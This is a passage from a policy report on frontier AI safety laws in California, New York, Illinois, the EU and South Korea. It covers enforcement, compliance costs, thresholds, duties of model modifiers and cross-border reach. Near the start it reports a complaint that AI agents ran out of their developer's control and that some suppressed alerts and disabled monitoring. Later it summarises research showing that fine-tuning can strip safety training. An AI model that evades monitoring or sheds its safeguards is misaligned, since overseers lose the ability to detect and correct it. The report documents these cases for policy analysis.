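The investigation produced information that had not become public under the reporting rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The complaint does not show that the others were serious, and some may have been trivial. But the Attorney General's office says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the full set and answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

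The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident cannot help much if the company's monitoring fails to detect it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says that OpenAI reported in October that agents used within the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That conduct comes closer than the July intrusion to SB 53's category of models that deceive their developer. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the conduct to the state.

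None of this has been tested at trial. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company cites the technical and independent reports it has published since July, as well as stronger safeguards.

The state seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring the theoretical maximum to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up related profits. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models might affect safety more than any of these payments, and SB 53's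 penalty provision could not replace such an order.

Four non-profits used the same older law, the Unfair Competition Law, to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders but no damages. The non-profits could not have sued under SB 53. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they themselves lost money or property.

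### Who has the expertise to verify

In their report on the first year of SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify". Governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules that will last, but waiting may lead to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence, which public bodies should then check. Ziosi and colleagues also ask California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, since models might then improve faster than officials could assess them.

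The careers of the report's contributors show how few people can do this work. One of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served on its advisory group and had earlier proposed entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, now works at OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but they will make it harder for Illinois to find auditors who understand frontier models and have no ties to their developers.

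## What does compliance cost, and does a narrow scope spare other companies?

Frontier duties probably cost covered developers little compared with what they spend on training, though the evidence on the amount is poor. Companies that don't meet the thresholds avoid the direct cost. But in South Korea and the EU, these duties are part of larger laws that many more companies must follow.

### What the estimates measure

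There seems to be no thorough public estimate of what the frontier laws now in force cost a developer. Legislatures usually estimate what a bill will cost the state. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) analyzes the bill as it stood that July and gives no figure for developers. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some outside consultants. Even that estimate is out of date, because the July version included audits from 2030 and sent incident reports to the Attorney General.

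The closest thing to an official estimate of developers' compliance burden comes from a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed under President Biden's executive order. The rule would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to BIS every quarter. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, divides this by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If the rule covered only five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

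Three trade associations told BIS that its estimate was much too low. One executive suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. That would be at least $1,700 an hour for the 333 hours BIS estimated, so she must have expected far more work than BIS did. She runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so she may not know what frontier developers spend.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Their estimates for the BIS rule were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours in the first year. Rinehart concludes that official estimates tend to be too low, but for this rule one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another's was close to it.

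Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) used a similar method on an early version of the RAISE Act. The chatbots estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. California's economists have used rates of $56.40 an hour for a mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, and $100.61 for lawyers alone. At those rates, the first year would cost between about $60,000 and $283,000. People who can evaluate a frontier model earn much more, but even at $500 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to only $1.4 million. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and New York has since dropped some of the duties they considered.

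Most European studies address other questions. Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022) examines small and medium-sized companies, and predates the EU's rules for the most capable models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers general-purpose models. It expresses compliance costs as a percentage of total investment in each model, a sensible measure for developers that spend far more than they earn. But it analysed a draft article that the final Act replaced.

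Audits could become one of the larger expenses. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, so no developer has yet had to buy an audit under it. An audit by six specialists working for three months at $400 an hour each would cost about $1.2 million, and a shortage of qualified auditors could raise the price. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that mandatory audits would create inflexible costs without making models safer, but it doesn't estimate those costs.

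An estimate should also separate the cost of the law from that of work a company would do anyway. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. For them, the laws mainly add the cost of legal review, extra filings and, in Illinois, the audit. A developer starting without a framework would pay more.

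### A fixed cost of $5 million

Suppose compliance costs every company $5 million a year, whatever its size. This is deliberately higher than the estimates above.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.025% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $10 million | 50% |

The main economic argument for a narrow scope is that a cost the largest company would barely notice could put the smallest out of business. This also helps explain a late change to SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The same $5 million would be 5% of revenue for a company at the old threshold and 1% at the new one.

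However, comparing compliance costs with revenue can exaggerate the burden on a well-funded start-up. A company with $10 million in revenue could train a frontier model only with investors' money. The hypothetical start-up in the earlier example has $40 million in revenue and spends $1.5 billion a year on research and development. Compliance would cost 12.5% of its revenue but only 0.33% of its research and development budget, so it could probably afford the full duties.

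The example also leaves out delayed releases, which could cost much more than $5 million. If the invented laboratory expected a new model to bring in a quarter of its $8 billion in yearly revenue, each month of delay would postpone about $167 million in sales. The real loss would be smaller, since some customers would keep paying for the old model. A delay that prevents a serious accident may even save the company money.

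Staff time is also hard to price. A researcher who spends a month documenting tests can't spend that month improving them, and few people could take over. The cost isn't really fixed either, because a company that releases six models a year has more to test and document than one that releases a single model.

### Narrow rules inside broad laws

The total cost of a rule depends on how many companies must comply as well as the cost to each. A rule that cost 12 developers $5 million each would cost $60 million in total, while one that cost 20,000 companies $30,000 each would cost $600 million.

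California's privacy rules require businesses to assess risky uses of personal data and to let people opt out when software makes significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. The state's economists estimated that a first risk assessment would take 120 hours and cost about $6,800. The changes for automated decisions would take another 240 to 360 hours of programming and cost $22,000 to $33,000. According to Rinehart, the economists considered scenarios covering between 13,082 and 52,326 businesses and put the first-year cost of the two requirements at about $1 billion.

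Even assuming the lowest number of businesses, the risk assessments alone would take about 1.6 million hours in the first year. BIS expected its frontier rule to take 5,000 hours. If that estimate was ten times too low, its rule would take only about 3% as many hours as the risk assessments.

Public bodies would also have to comply with broad rules when they use AI. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill* collects cost estimates for AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. The State Controller's Office expected to spend about $3.6 million between 2025 and 2028, and the courts might have needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state's main expense is supervising the companies covered, which Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates at about five to eight.

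The table compares the reach of narrow and broad rules. The figures for the broad rules are only rough estimates of scale.

| Rules | Companies covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | 5 to 8 | Brookings' estimate |
| EU: models with systemic risk | 5 to 15 | Expectation of the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter |
| South Korea: Article 32 | Possibly none | Government's view in January 2026 |
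| South Korea: high-impact AI and labelling | Probably thousands | Guess from the size of the country's AI industry |
| EU: high-risk AI | 15,000 to 45,000 | Share of companies that use AI |
| Colorado: AI Act as first passed in 2024 | 2,000 to 8,000 | California's privacy figures, scaled by population |

The EU estimate starts from about 1.5 million companies with at least ten employees. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, about a fifth of them used AI in 2025. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Applying that share to the roughly 300,000 companies that used AI gives 15,000 to 45,000 companies. Most of these would use a system that someone else built and have lighter duties than its provider.

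Colorado's law dealt with AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Rinehart notes that its provisions on risk assessment and automated decisions are similar to California's. Colorado has about 15% of California's population, and scaling California's figures by that share gives the range in the table. The true number could be quite different, because the two states exempt different businesses.

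In South Korea, Article 32 is one part of a much broader Act. Article 31 requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and to label generated content. Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, and ITIF criticizes them for requiring extensive self-assessment, documentation and risk reporting. ITIF also argues that the Act's definition of an AI system is so loose that it could include a statistical model in a spreadsheet. To count as high-impact, a system must also belong to one of the ten sensitive fields. Few spreadsheets would qualify, but a start-up can easily meet that condition.

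A Seoul company with $2 million in yearly revenue that sells software for screening job applicants would pay nothing under Article 32, which sets out the safety assurance duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, but it would still have the Act's duties for high-impact AI. If those duties took as much work as California's rules on risk assessment and automated decisions, they would cost the company about $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year, or 1.4% to 2% of its revenue. That is a larger share than a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue would pay in the $5 million example.

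The EU has the same structure, and complaints about the AI Act often concern its broader parts. The German AI Association (2026) says the Act's implementation has disproportionately burdened start-ups and other small companies. It cites the Commission's projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as a sign of the problem's size. But the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives that figure for a whole package of digital measures, of which the AI changes were only a part.

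Very few German start-ups train models above 10^25 FLOP, so most of the burden the association describes must come from other duties, and narrowing the systemic-risk tier would do little for these start-ups. The European Commission proposed remedies that fit this explanation, such as extending simplified technical documentation to somewhat larger companies and requiring less registration for some AI in sensitive fields.

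California passed SB 53 as a separate law, so its cost is easier to isolate. But a start-up there may still have to follow the state's privacy rules.

### Do narrow rules protect start-ups or large companies?

Supporters of narrow rules expect them to protect start-ups. An analysis of SB 1047 for the California Assembly called that bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that used more than $100 million of computing power. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, prefers SB 53 for similar reasons. It says the law's limited scope and emphasis on disclosure leave room for experiments.

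They are right about the direct cost, since almost no start-up trains a model with 10^26 operations. But the protection depends on where legislators set the threshold. Reason describes a Michigan bill that would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The bill would cover the hypothetical start-up despite its low revenue. The EU's systemic-risk tier has no revenue test, so a European start-up that competes with the leading laboratories can face almost the same duties as they do.

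Critics worry that safety rules will entrench large companies, which already have lawyers, safety teams and published frameworks. This is most likely when a rule applies to everyone, because a large company can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more sales. A revenue threshold instead helps companies below it compete, since their largest competitors must pay to comply and they don't.

Large companies regain their advantage over developers just above the threshold. A developer that has recently passed $500 million must write a framework, set up its filings and, in Illinois, find an auditor. Its larger competitors may have done most of this years earlier. In the $5 million example, the newcomer pays 1% of revenue and the $20 billion company pays 0.025%. That difference of about one percentage point is unlikely to matter much in an industry where a single training run can cost tens or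 hundreds of millions of dollars.

The main risk to competition is probably slow or unpredictable evaluation rather than paperwork. An established company can keep selling last year's model while it finishes testing the new one, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. Reason warns that SB 53's quarterly summaries could become a formality if companies have to file them even when nothing has changed. That would waste some money, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to write four short documents a year.

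### Would companies stay small to avoid the rules?

Size thresholds have changed companies' behaviour in other fields. In France, many labour rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size, including productive ones that would otherwise have grown. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced stricter rules for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and even stricter rules for those with more than $50 billion. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks slightly below these thresholds slowed their growth.

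Frontier developers have less reason to stay below the threshold. If a developer keeps half of every extra dollar of revenue after its other costs, another $10 million in sales would pay for $5 million of compliance. Only a developer whose revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $510 million would therefore gain by staying below the threshold. An AI company whose yearly revenue is doubling every year would pass through that range in less than two weeks, whereas a French workshop can stay at 49 employees for decades.

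A company in that range could move some December sales into January, but this would probably delay the duties by only a year because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. The incentive to stay below the threshold would be stronger if compliance cost more. If it cost $100 million a year, including the cost of delayed releases, a developer would be better off below the threshold unless it expected to earn more than $700 million.

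Splitting into smaller companies would not help a developer avoid the revenue threshold, because the American laws add together the revenue of affiliates. Avoiding the compute threshold would be easier. A developer that keeps every model at or below 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue, and better training methods allow more capable models within that limit.

Companies might also move. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) considered this when it analyzed a proposed ballot measure to create a frontier AI commission. It thought companies could change their research or investment plans in response, but called the outcome uncertain. Moving would do little to avoid New York's law, which also applies to models developed elsewhere but deployed in the state.

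### Size, risk and the ability to pay

CCIA objects that small developers can produce models as capable and risky as those of large developers, and that both California and New York focus on the wrong thing. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he made the related complaint that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, makes much the same complaint about tests based on the cost of compute.

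Size is a poor measure of danger, but the obvious remedy would be to cover more companies, and CCIA opposed both states' bills. Applying the full duties to small developers would recreate the problem in the $5 million example.

Revenue is more useful as a measure of what a company can afford. A legislature could require safety tests for any dangerous model and pay for them when the developer is small. SB 53's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support AI research and safety testing, could help. California estimated that planning the cluster would cost $2.5 million, more than the Justice Department's first-year cost for the whole bill. That part of the law depends on the legislature funding it.

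### New York's supervisory fee

According to the fiscal analysis of SB 53, California taxpayers would fund supervision through the state's general budget. New York's RAISE Act instead requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the state's direct and indirect costs of administering the law. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although the new office within the Department of Financial Services must also handle their incident reports. The department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision.

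The statute doesn't set a maximum or specify what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $2 million a year, about what California's Justice Department expected to spend, and ten companies are covered. Equal shares would be $200,000 each. If shares were instead proportional to revenue, and the ten companies' combined revenue were $1 trillion, a company with $400 billion would pay $800,000 and one with $600 million would pay $1,200. Basing shares on revenue would be easier on a growing company, and the office could settle the question by making a rule.

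A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share. If it pays late, the office can hold a hearing and charge it an amount equal to the fees it owes. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this charge is a penalty on top of the debt or just a way to collect it.

The fee is probably small for now, since the office has just begun to hire. But its costs will rise as it takes on technical staff, and because so few companies share them, each would notice a large increase. California's proposed commission gives an idea of how far costs could rise. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected it to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with fees, assessments and penalties covering most of that. If eight companies split a $30 million budget equally, each would pay $3.75 million, nearly as much as the whole cost of compliance in the $5 million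 example.

The proposed second version of the RAISE Act could cost developers much more than that. It would require independent audits and could limit the computing resources AI companies use, according to StateScoop. A binding limit on compute would matter far more than any fee to a company that spends billions of dollars a year on chips.

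## How can the duties reach companies outside the group?

Rules for frontier developers can affect a company that has never trained a frontier model if it modifies another developer's model, buys access to one, downloads one whose weights are public, or sells an AI product in a country whose law applies to foreign companies. Modifying a model can have the most serious consequences, because the company may take on duties meant for the original developer.

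### The one-third test

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) estimates that thousands of companies and individuals modify models that others trained. It notes that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of existing ones. If frontier duties applied to everyone who altered a model, the rules would no longer be narrow.

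The EU's AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a model. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

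The hypothetical retailer fine-tuned a model that had taken 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The threshold is a third of that, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The retailer used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so it could do 250 times as much fine-tuning before reaching the threshold. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed number, a light adjustment to a huge model would count as more significant than a thorough reworking of a small one.

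If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For the retailer, the substitute would be a fifteenth of the true threshold. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

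A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change. The EU's amendments of July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe.

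The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but expects more to meet it as companies use more compute for modifications. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, Orrick, notes that the guidelines do not settle whether several smaller modifications are counted together, and advises companies to keep a running total.

Orrick also infers that the original provider stays responsible for a modifier's changes below one third, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. That exception could matter a great deal, since companies often rename the models they fine-tune. It also fits poorly with the Commission's statement that only a significant change makes a modifier a provider.

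The test's main weakness is that a small amount of compute can change a model considerably, as DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 showed. The Commission could still call such a change significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but a company can't easily predict when it would. As alternatives, a study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre considers comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models directly, or using proxies such as compute and data. It warns that a threshold is hard to set either way and calls for experiments on how well the proxies predict changes in behaviour.

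### One modification under three sets of rules

South Korea's draft notice has no equivalent of the one-third test. A company takes on every Article 32 duty if it brings an AI into scope by substantially modifying it, according to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), the English version of its comment to the ministry.

Suppose one company trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second company adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP by training it on about 2 trillion more tokens. The total is 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP.

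| | EU | South Korea's draft | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Systemic-risk duties | No Article 32 duties | Not a frontier developer |
| Modifier | Probably no provider duties, since it used only 5% of the original compute | All Article 32 duties, if the change is substantial and the other two conditions are met | Probably not a frontier developer |

Under the American law, the modified model appears to be a frontier model, as with the retailer, but neither company has itself used or intended to use more than 10^26 operations. The law would then cover the model but place no duties on anyone. A court might avoid this odd result by attributing all the operations to the modifier.

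As BSA describes the South Korean draft, its clause on modifiers would not apply to a company that changes a model already in scope, however dangerous the changes, because the company would not be bringing the model into scope. But a model above 10^26 FLOP might be outside Article 32 only because it poses no broad, serious risk, and a company that removed the model's safeguards could bring it into scope with very little compute. This second case may be more realistic, since the government believed in January that no existing model met all three conditions.

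### Should a modifier answer for the whole model?

BSA objects that fine-tuning a model does not give a company access to the model's training data, architecture, evaluation results or known limitations. Because Article 32 also covers training, the fine-tuning company would have to document how the model was built, even though it knows less about this than the original developer. The original developer would have no duties if its own model was below the threshold. BSA argues that companies that modify a model should be responsible only for the risks of their own changes, and that the original developer should not automatically be responsible for changes made by others.

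BSA is right about the paperwork, because a company that modifies a model can't explain how the original developer chose the training data, and a rule requiring it to will produce guesswork. The objection is weaker for testing, because the company can check whether the finished model helps with a cyberattack without knowing how the developer trained it.

Some dangers also come from the two companies' work combined. A base model might contain a lot of information about pathogens but refuse dangerous questions, and a customer's fine-tuning might weaken the refusals. If each company were responsible only for its own contribution, each could blame the other.

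Williams and colleagues cite experimental evidence for this worry. Researchers have undone models' safety training fairly cheaply while preserving most of the models' abilities. One team used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. Another found that training on harmless, commonly used data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. These experiments date mostly from 2023 and 2024, so newer safeguards may hold up better. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of real harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

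They expect legislators will have to require original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, for example by limiting what customers can change. This keeps the rules narrow, but it may make developers too restrictive, and a regulator may be unable to act against a modifier if the developer's precautions fail. They would therefore keep the option of imposing duties directly on modifiers that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

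CCIA (2025) asked South Korea to exempt all fine-tuned versions of a covered base model. That would give companies that modify models certainty about their duties, but it would also exempt a company that deliberately removed the safeguards. A better rule would require a company to test its modified model if the changes could plausibly weaken safeguards or add dangerous abilities. It would also require the original developer to share the evaluation results needed for comparison.

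### Where the model ends and the system begins

A company can change a product built on a model without changing the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model, while adding a search tool or an output filter changes only the system.

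Whether Article 32 applies to models or systems affects how many companies have duties. If it applies to models, a developer can assess its model once, and the companies that build translation apps or chatbots on it don't have to repeat the work. If it applies to systems, each product might need its own assessment. CCIA complained about this duplication in 2025, and BSA was still asking the ministry in August 2026 to apply the article to models.

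However, a rule based only on the model can miss a change in risk. Tools, and software that lets a model work through a long task in steps, can make the model much more capable without adding to its training compute, so the one-third test doesn't count them. Developers can partly address this by testing a model with the tools its users are likely to give it, as the EU Code requires, but they can't anticipate every product.

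Courts and regulators have had to decide whether an application or its underlying model is at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the application rather than the model because the application's own components had led the model to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

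Under EU rules, a developer keeps its duties for a general-purpose model when the model becomes part of a product, and the company selling the product may have separate duties for the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that if a change makes a system high-risk, the company that made the change may become the system's provider. Companies outside high-risk fields may then have to support that company's compliance.

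### What customers receive and what developers may ask for

Most customers will never come near the one-third threshold, but the rules can still affect them through their suppliers, sometimes to their benefit. For example, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on their models about each model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and training data. The European Commission says providers must supply this information proactively, so a small firm does not have to negotiate for it.

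The Act does not require a customer that makes smaller changes to report them to the provider. Orrick therefore recommends that providers use contracts to require customers to report their modifications, accept audits, supply documents, pay for updates to the provider's disclosures and cover any fine that their own breach causes. Providers could also restrict the kinds of fine-tuning they allow.

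A contract clause that makes a customer cover its supplier's fines could be dangerous for a small company. The maximum EU fine for the invented laboratory is 3% of its $8 billion in revenue, or $240 million, which is six times the invented start-up's yearly revenue. A start-up that agreed to cover such a fine would take on much of the financial risk of a law that might place no duty on it directly. A sensible customer would ask for a cap, but it might have too little bargaining power to get one.

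Orrick's list is legal advice and does not show how often developers use such terms. The documented cases are more modest. Williams and colleagues note that some developers disclaim liability for downstream modifications. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 could also affect customers doing legitimate biology work. But the company introduced them under its own policy, before the EU and Californian duties applied, so the case doesn't show that frontier laws impose costs on customers.

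These laws may lead developers to check customers' identities, but that is still mostly a prediction. If developers follow the examples in METR's template and the EU Code, security firms and biology laboratories will probably notice first, through slower access or requests for proof of identity. Companies that use the same models for tasks such as summarising invoices may notice no change.

### Models that anyone can download

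A developer that serves a model from its own computers can block a customer or withdraw a faulty version. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies and usually can't see what people do with them. Contract terms are little help against someone the developer can't identify.

The EU exempts developers of many open-source models from documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, and may not charge for it. According to the European Commission, a licence that allows only research use, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. Reporting and audit clauses like Orrick's could also disqualify a model, although the Commission accepts proportionate safety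 restrictions.

The developer of a model with systemic risk has the full duties even if it gives the model away. It must do most of the useful work before release, while it still controls the weights.

A company that downloads such a model and runs it unchanged on its own computers does not normally become a provider. If it modifies the model, the one-third test applies. A company that holds the weights can examine its modified model more closely than one that fine-tunes through a developer's service, so Williams and colleagues think it may be better placed to find and reduce the risks it has added. When a company fine-tunes through a service, the Commission would consider who controls the weights when deciding which company made the modification.

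Platforms that host open models have a lighter role. If a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the Commission treats the developer, not the host, as the provider. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that the Act barely considers these platforms, even though they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. If someone discovered a flaw in a model, a platform could warn people who had downloaded it, but it could not delete their copies.

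### Companies that sell from abroad

South Korea's rule on domestic representatives, which Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) locates in Article 36 of the AI Basic Act, covers some foreign companies without an office in the country. The International Trade Administration lists three tests, any one of which is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, about $6.6 million, in the previous year;
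- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The rule may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order to suspend a service or correct a breach.

These tests don't depend on training compute. The Act covers companies that use other developers' AI in their products as well as those that develop it, so the invented retailer might have to appoint a representative if it had no office in South Korea but offered its chatbot to customers there. Its $30 billion in revenue is far above the first threshold. The start-up's $40 million in revenue would meet the second test if it came from AI services, unless that test counts only South Korean sales.

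According to the law firm Cooley, the representative must answer the government's inquiries and handle safety reports, and a company that fails to appoint one can be fined up to 30 million won. Appointing a representative gives the ministry someone to contact, but it does not bring the company under Article 32, so the company doesn't have to assess a frontier model it didn't train.

The EU requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative regardless of revenue, unless the open-source exemption applies. Its rules can also reach a company that only builds a product on another developer's model. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids any use of its model in the EU, and a start-up launches an app containing the model in Paris anyway, the Commission would treat the start-up as the model's provider. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the start-up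 would also face systemic-risk duties, and probably a claim for breach of the model's licence. If the developer had not banned use in the EU, it would be the provider, even if it had supplied the model only outside the EU.

### Which companies have duties?

The table covers only the frontier rules and the representative requirements. A company in any row may have other duties because of how it uses AI, such as duties that apply to software used in hiring.

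| Company | Effect |
|---|---|
| Developer that meets a law's frontier tests | Real duties |
| Modifier that uses more than a third of the compute behind a systemic-risk model | Real duties in the EU |
| Modifier whose substantial change brings an AI under Article 32 | Real duties in South Korea, if the draft notice takes effect unchanged |
| Company that brings a model into the EU against its developer's clear ban | Real duties as the model's provider, including systemic-risk duties if the model qualifies |
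| Foreign company that meets a South Korean representative test | A real but limited duty to appoint a representative |
| Customer that builds on a covered model or fine-tunes it lightly | Indirect effects: better information, and possibly contract terms, blocked requests or identity checks |
| Platform that hosts open models | Mostly indirect effects, such as requests to share information |
| Company that only runs a small downloaded model on its own computers | Normally neither |

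## Can one compliance programme satisfy every jurisdiction?

A developer covered by several of these laws can do most of the underlying work once. It can assess its model against the widest list of risks, write one safety framework and run one incident process. It must still send different documents to different authorities, and no authority appears to accept another jurisdiction's filing in place of its own. In the United States, Congress could replace the three state laws with a single federal one.

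### One framework for the EU and California

The August 2025 version of METR's template for an imaginary developer followed the EU Code. The November 2025 version also draws on California's SB 53 and is meant to meet or exceed both sets of requirements, although METR warns that it may not fully comply. A key shows which clauses come from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which from neither.

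The Code and California's SB 53 cover mostly the same subjects. Both require a developer to explain how it sets thresholds, tests its models, secures their weights, assigns responsibility and responds to incidents. The Code usually requires more detail, so a framework that satisfies it will also cover most of California's list. Following the Code also directly helps a large developer meet SB 53's requirement to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. METR's template cites that requirement beside its stated aim of meeting the Code.

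A framework written only for California would fall well short in the EU. The EU's Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice, so METR added example methods that neither the Code nor California's law spells out.

California adds a few requirements of its own. The November template has new sections on internal-use risk reports and on a log of changes, which correspond to California's quarterly summaries and its duty to explain material changes. The template also adds a round of testing before a model runs significant internal operations. In the template's overview, the imaginary company promises to publish summaries of its framework. That would not be enough in California, which requires companies to publish the framework itself and allows redactions only for certain reasons.

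Using one document for every jurisdiction carries a legal risk, because California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the invented laboratory included its EU promises about harmful manipulation and then skipped a manipulation test, California's Attorney General might call that a breach of SB 53, even though the state's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might also report it as a deviation. The laboratory could reduce this risk by marking which clauses make up its American framework, much as METR's key does.

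### How New York and Illinois followed California

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 differed markedly from SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties. Governor Hochul made her approval conditional on an amendment. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* reports that legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026 and that it became law in March, "bringing New York neatly into alignment with California". The amendment removed New York's ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk.

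Illinois copied the milder law that New York had moved towards, but added a compulsory audit. Even its definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to those of the other two states, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), also from a law firm, reports that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, the Senate passed it almost unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

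California, New York and Illinois each let a developer comply through a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires outside audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois law. California's clause is in the section of SB 53 on incident reports, so a federal standard would probably replace only those reports. The clauses cover only federal standards, so neither a California filing nor compliance with the EU Code counts in New York or Illinois.

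### Where the programme has to split

Direct conflicts, in which one law forbids what another requires, seem rare. A developer can usually follow the strictest rule everywhere, but some work has to remain separate.

| Matter | Common approach | What remains separate |
|---|---|---|
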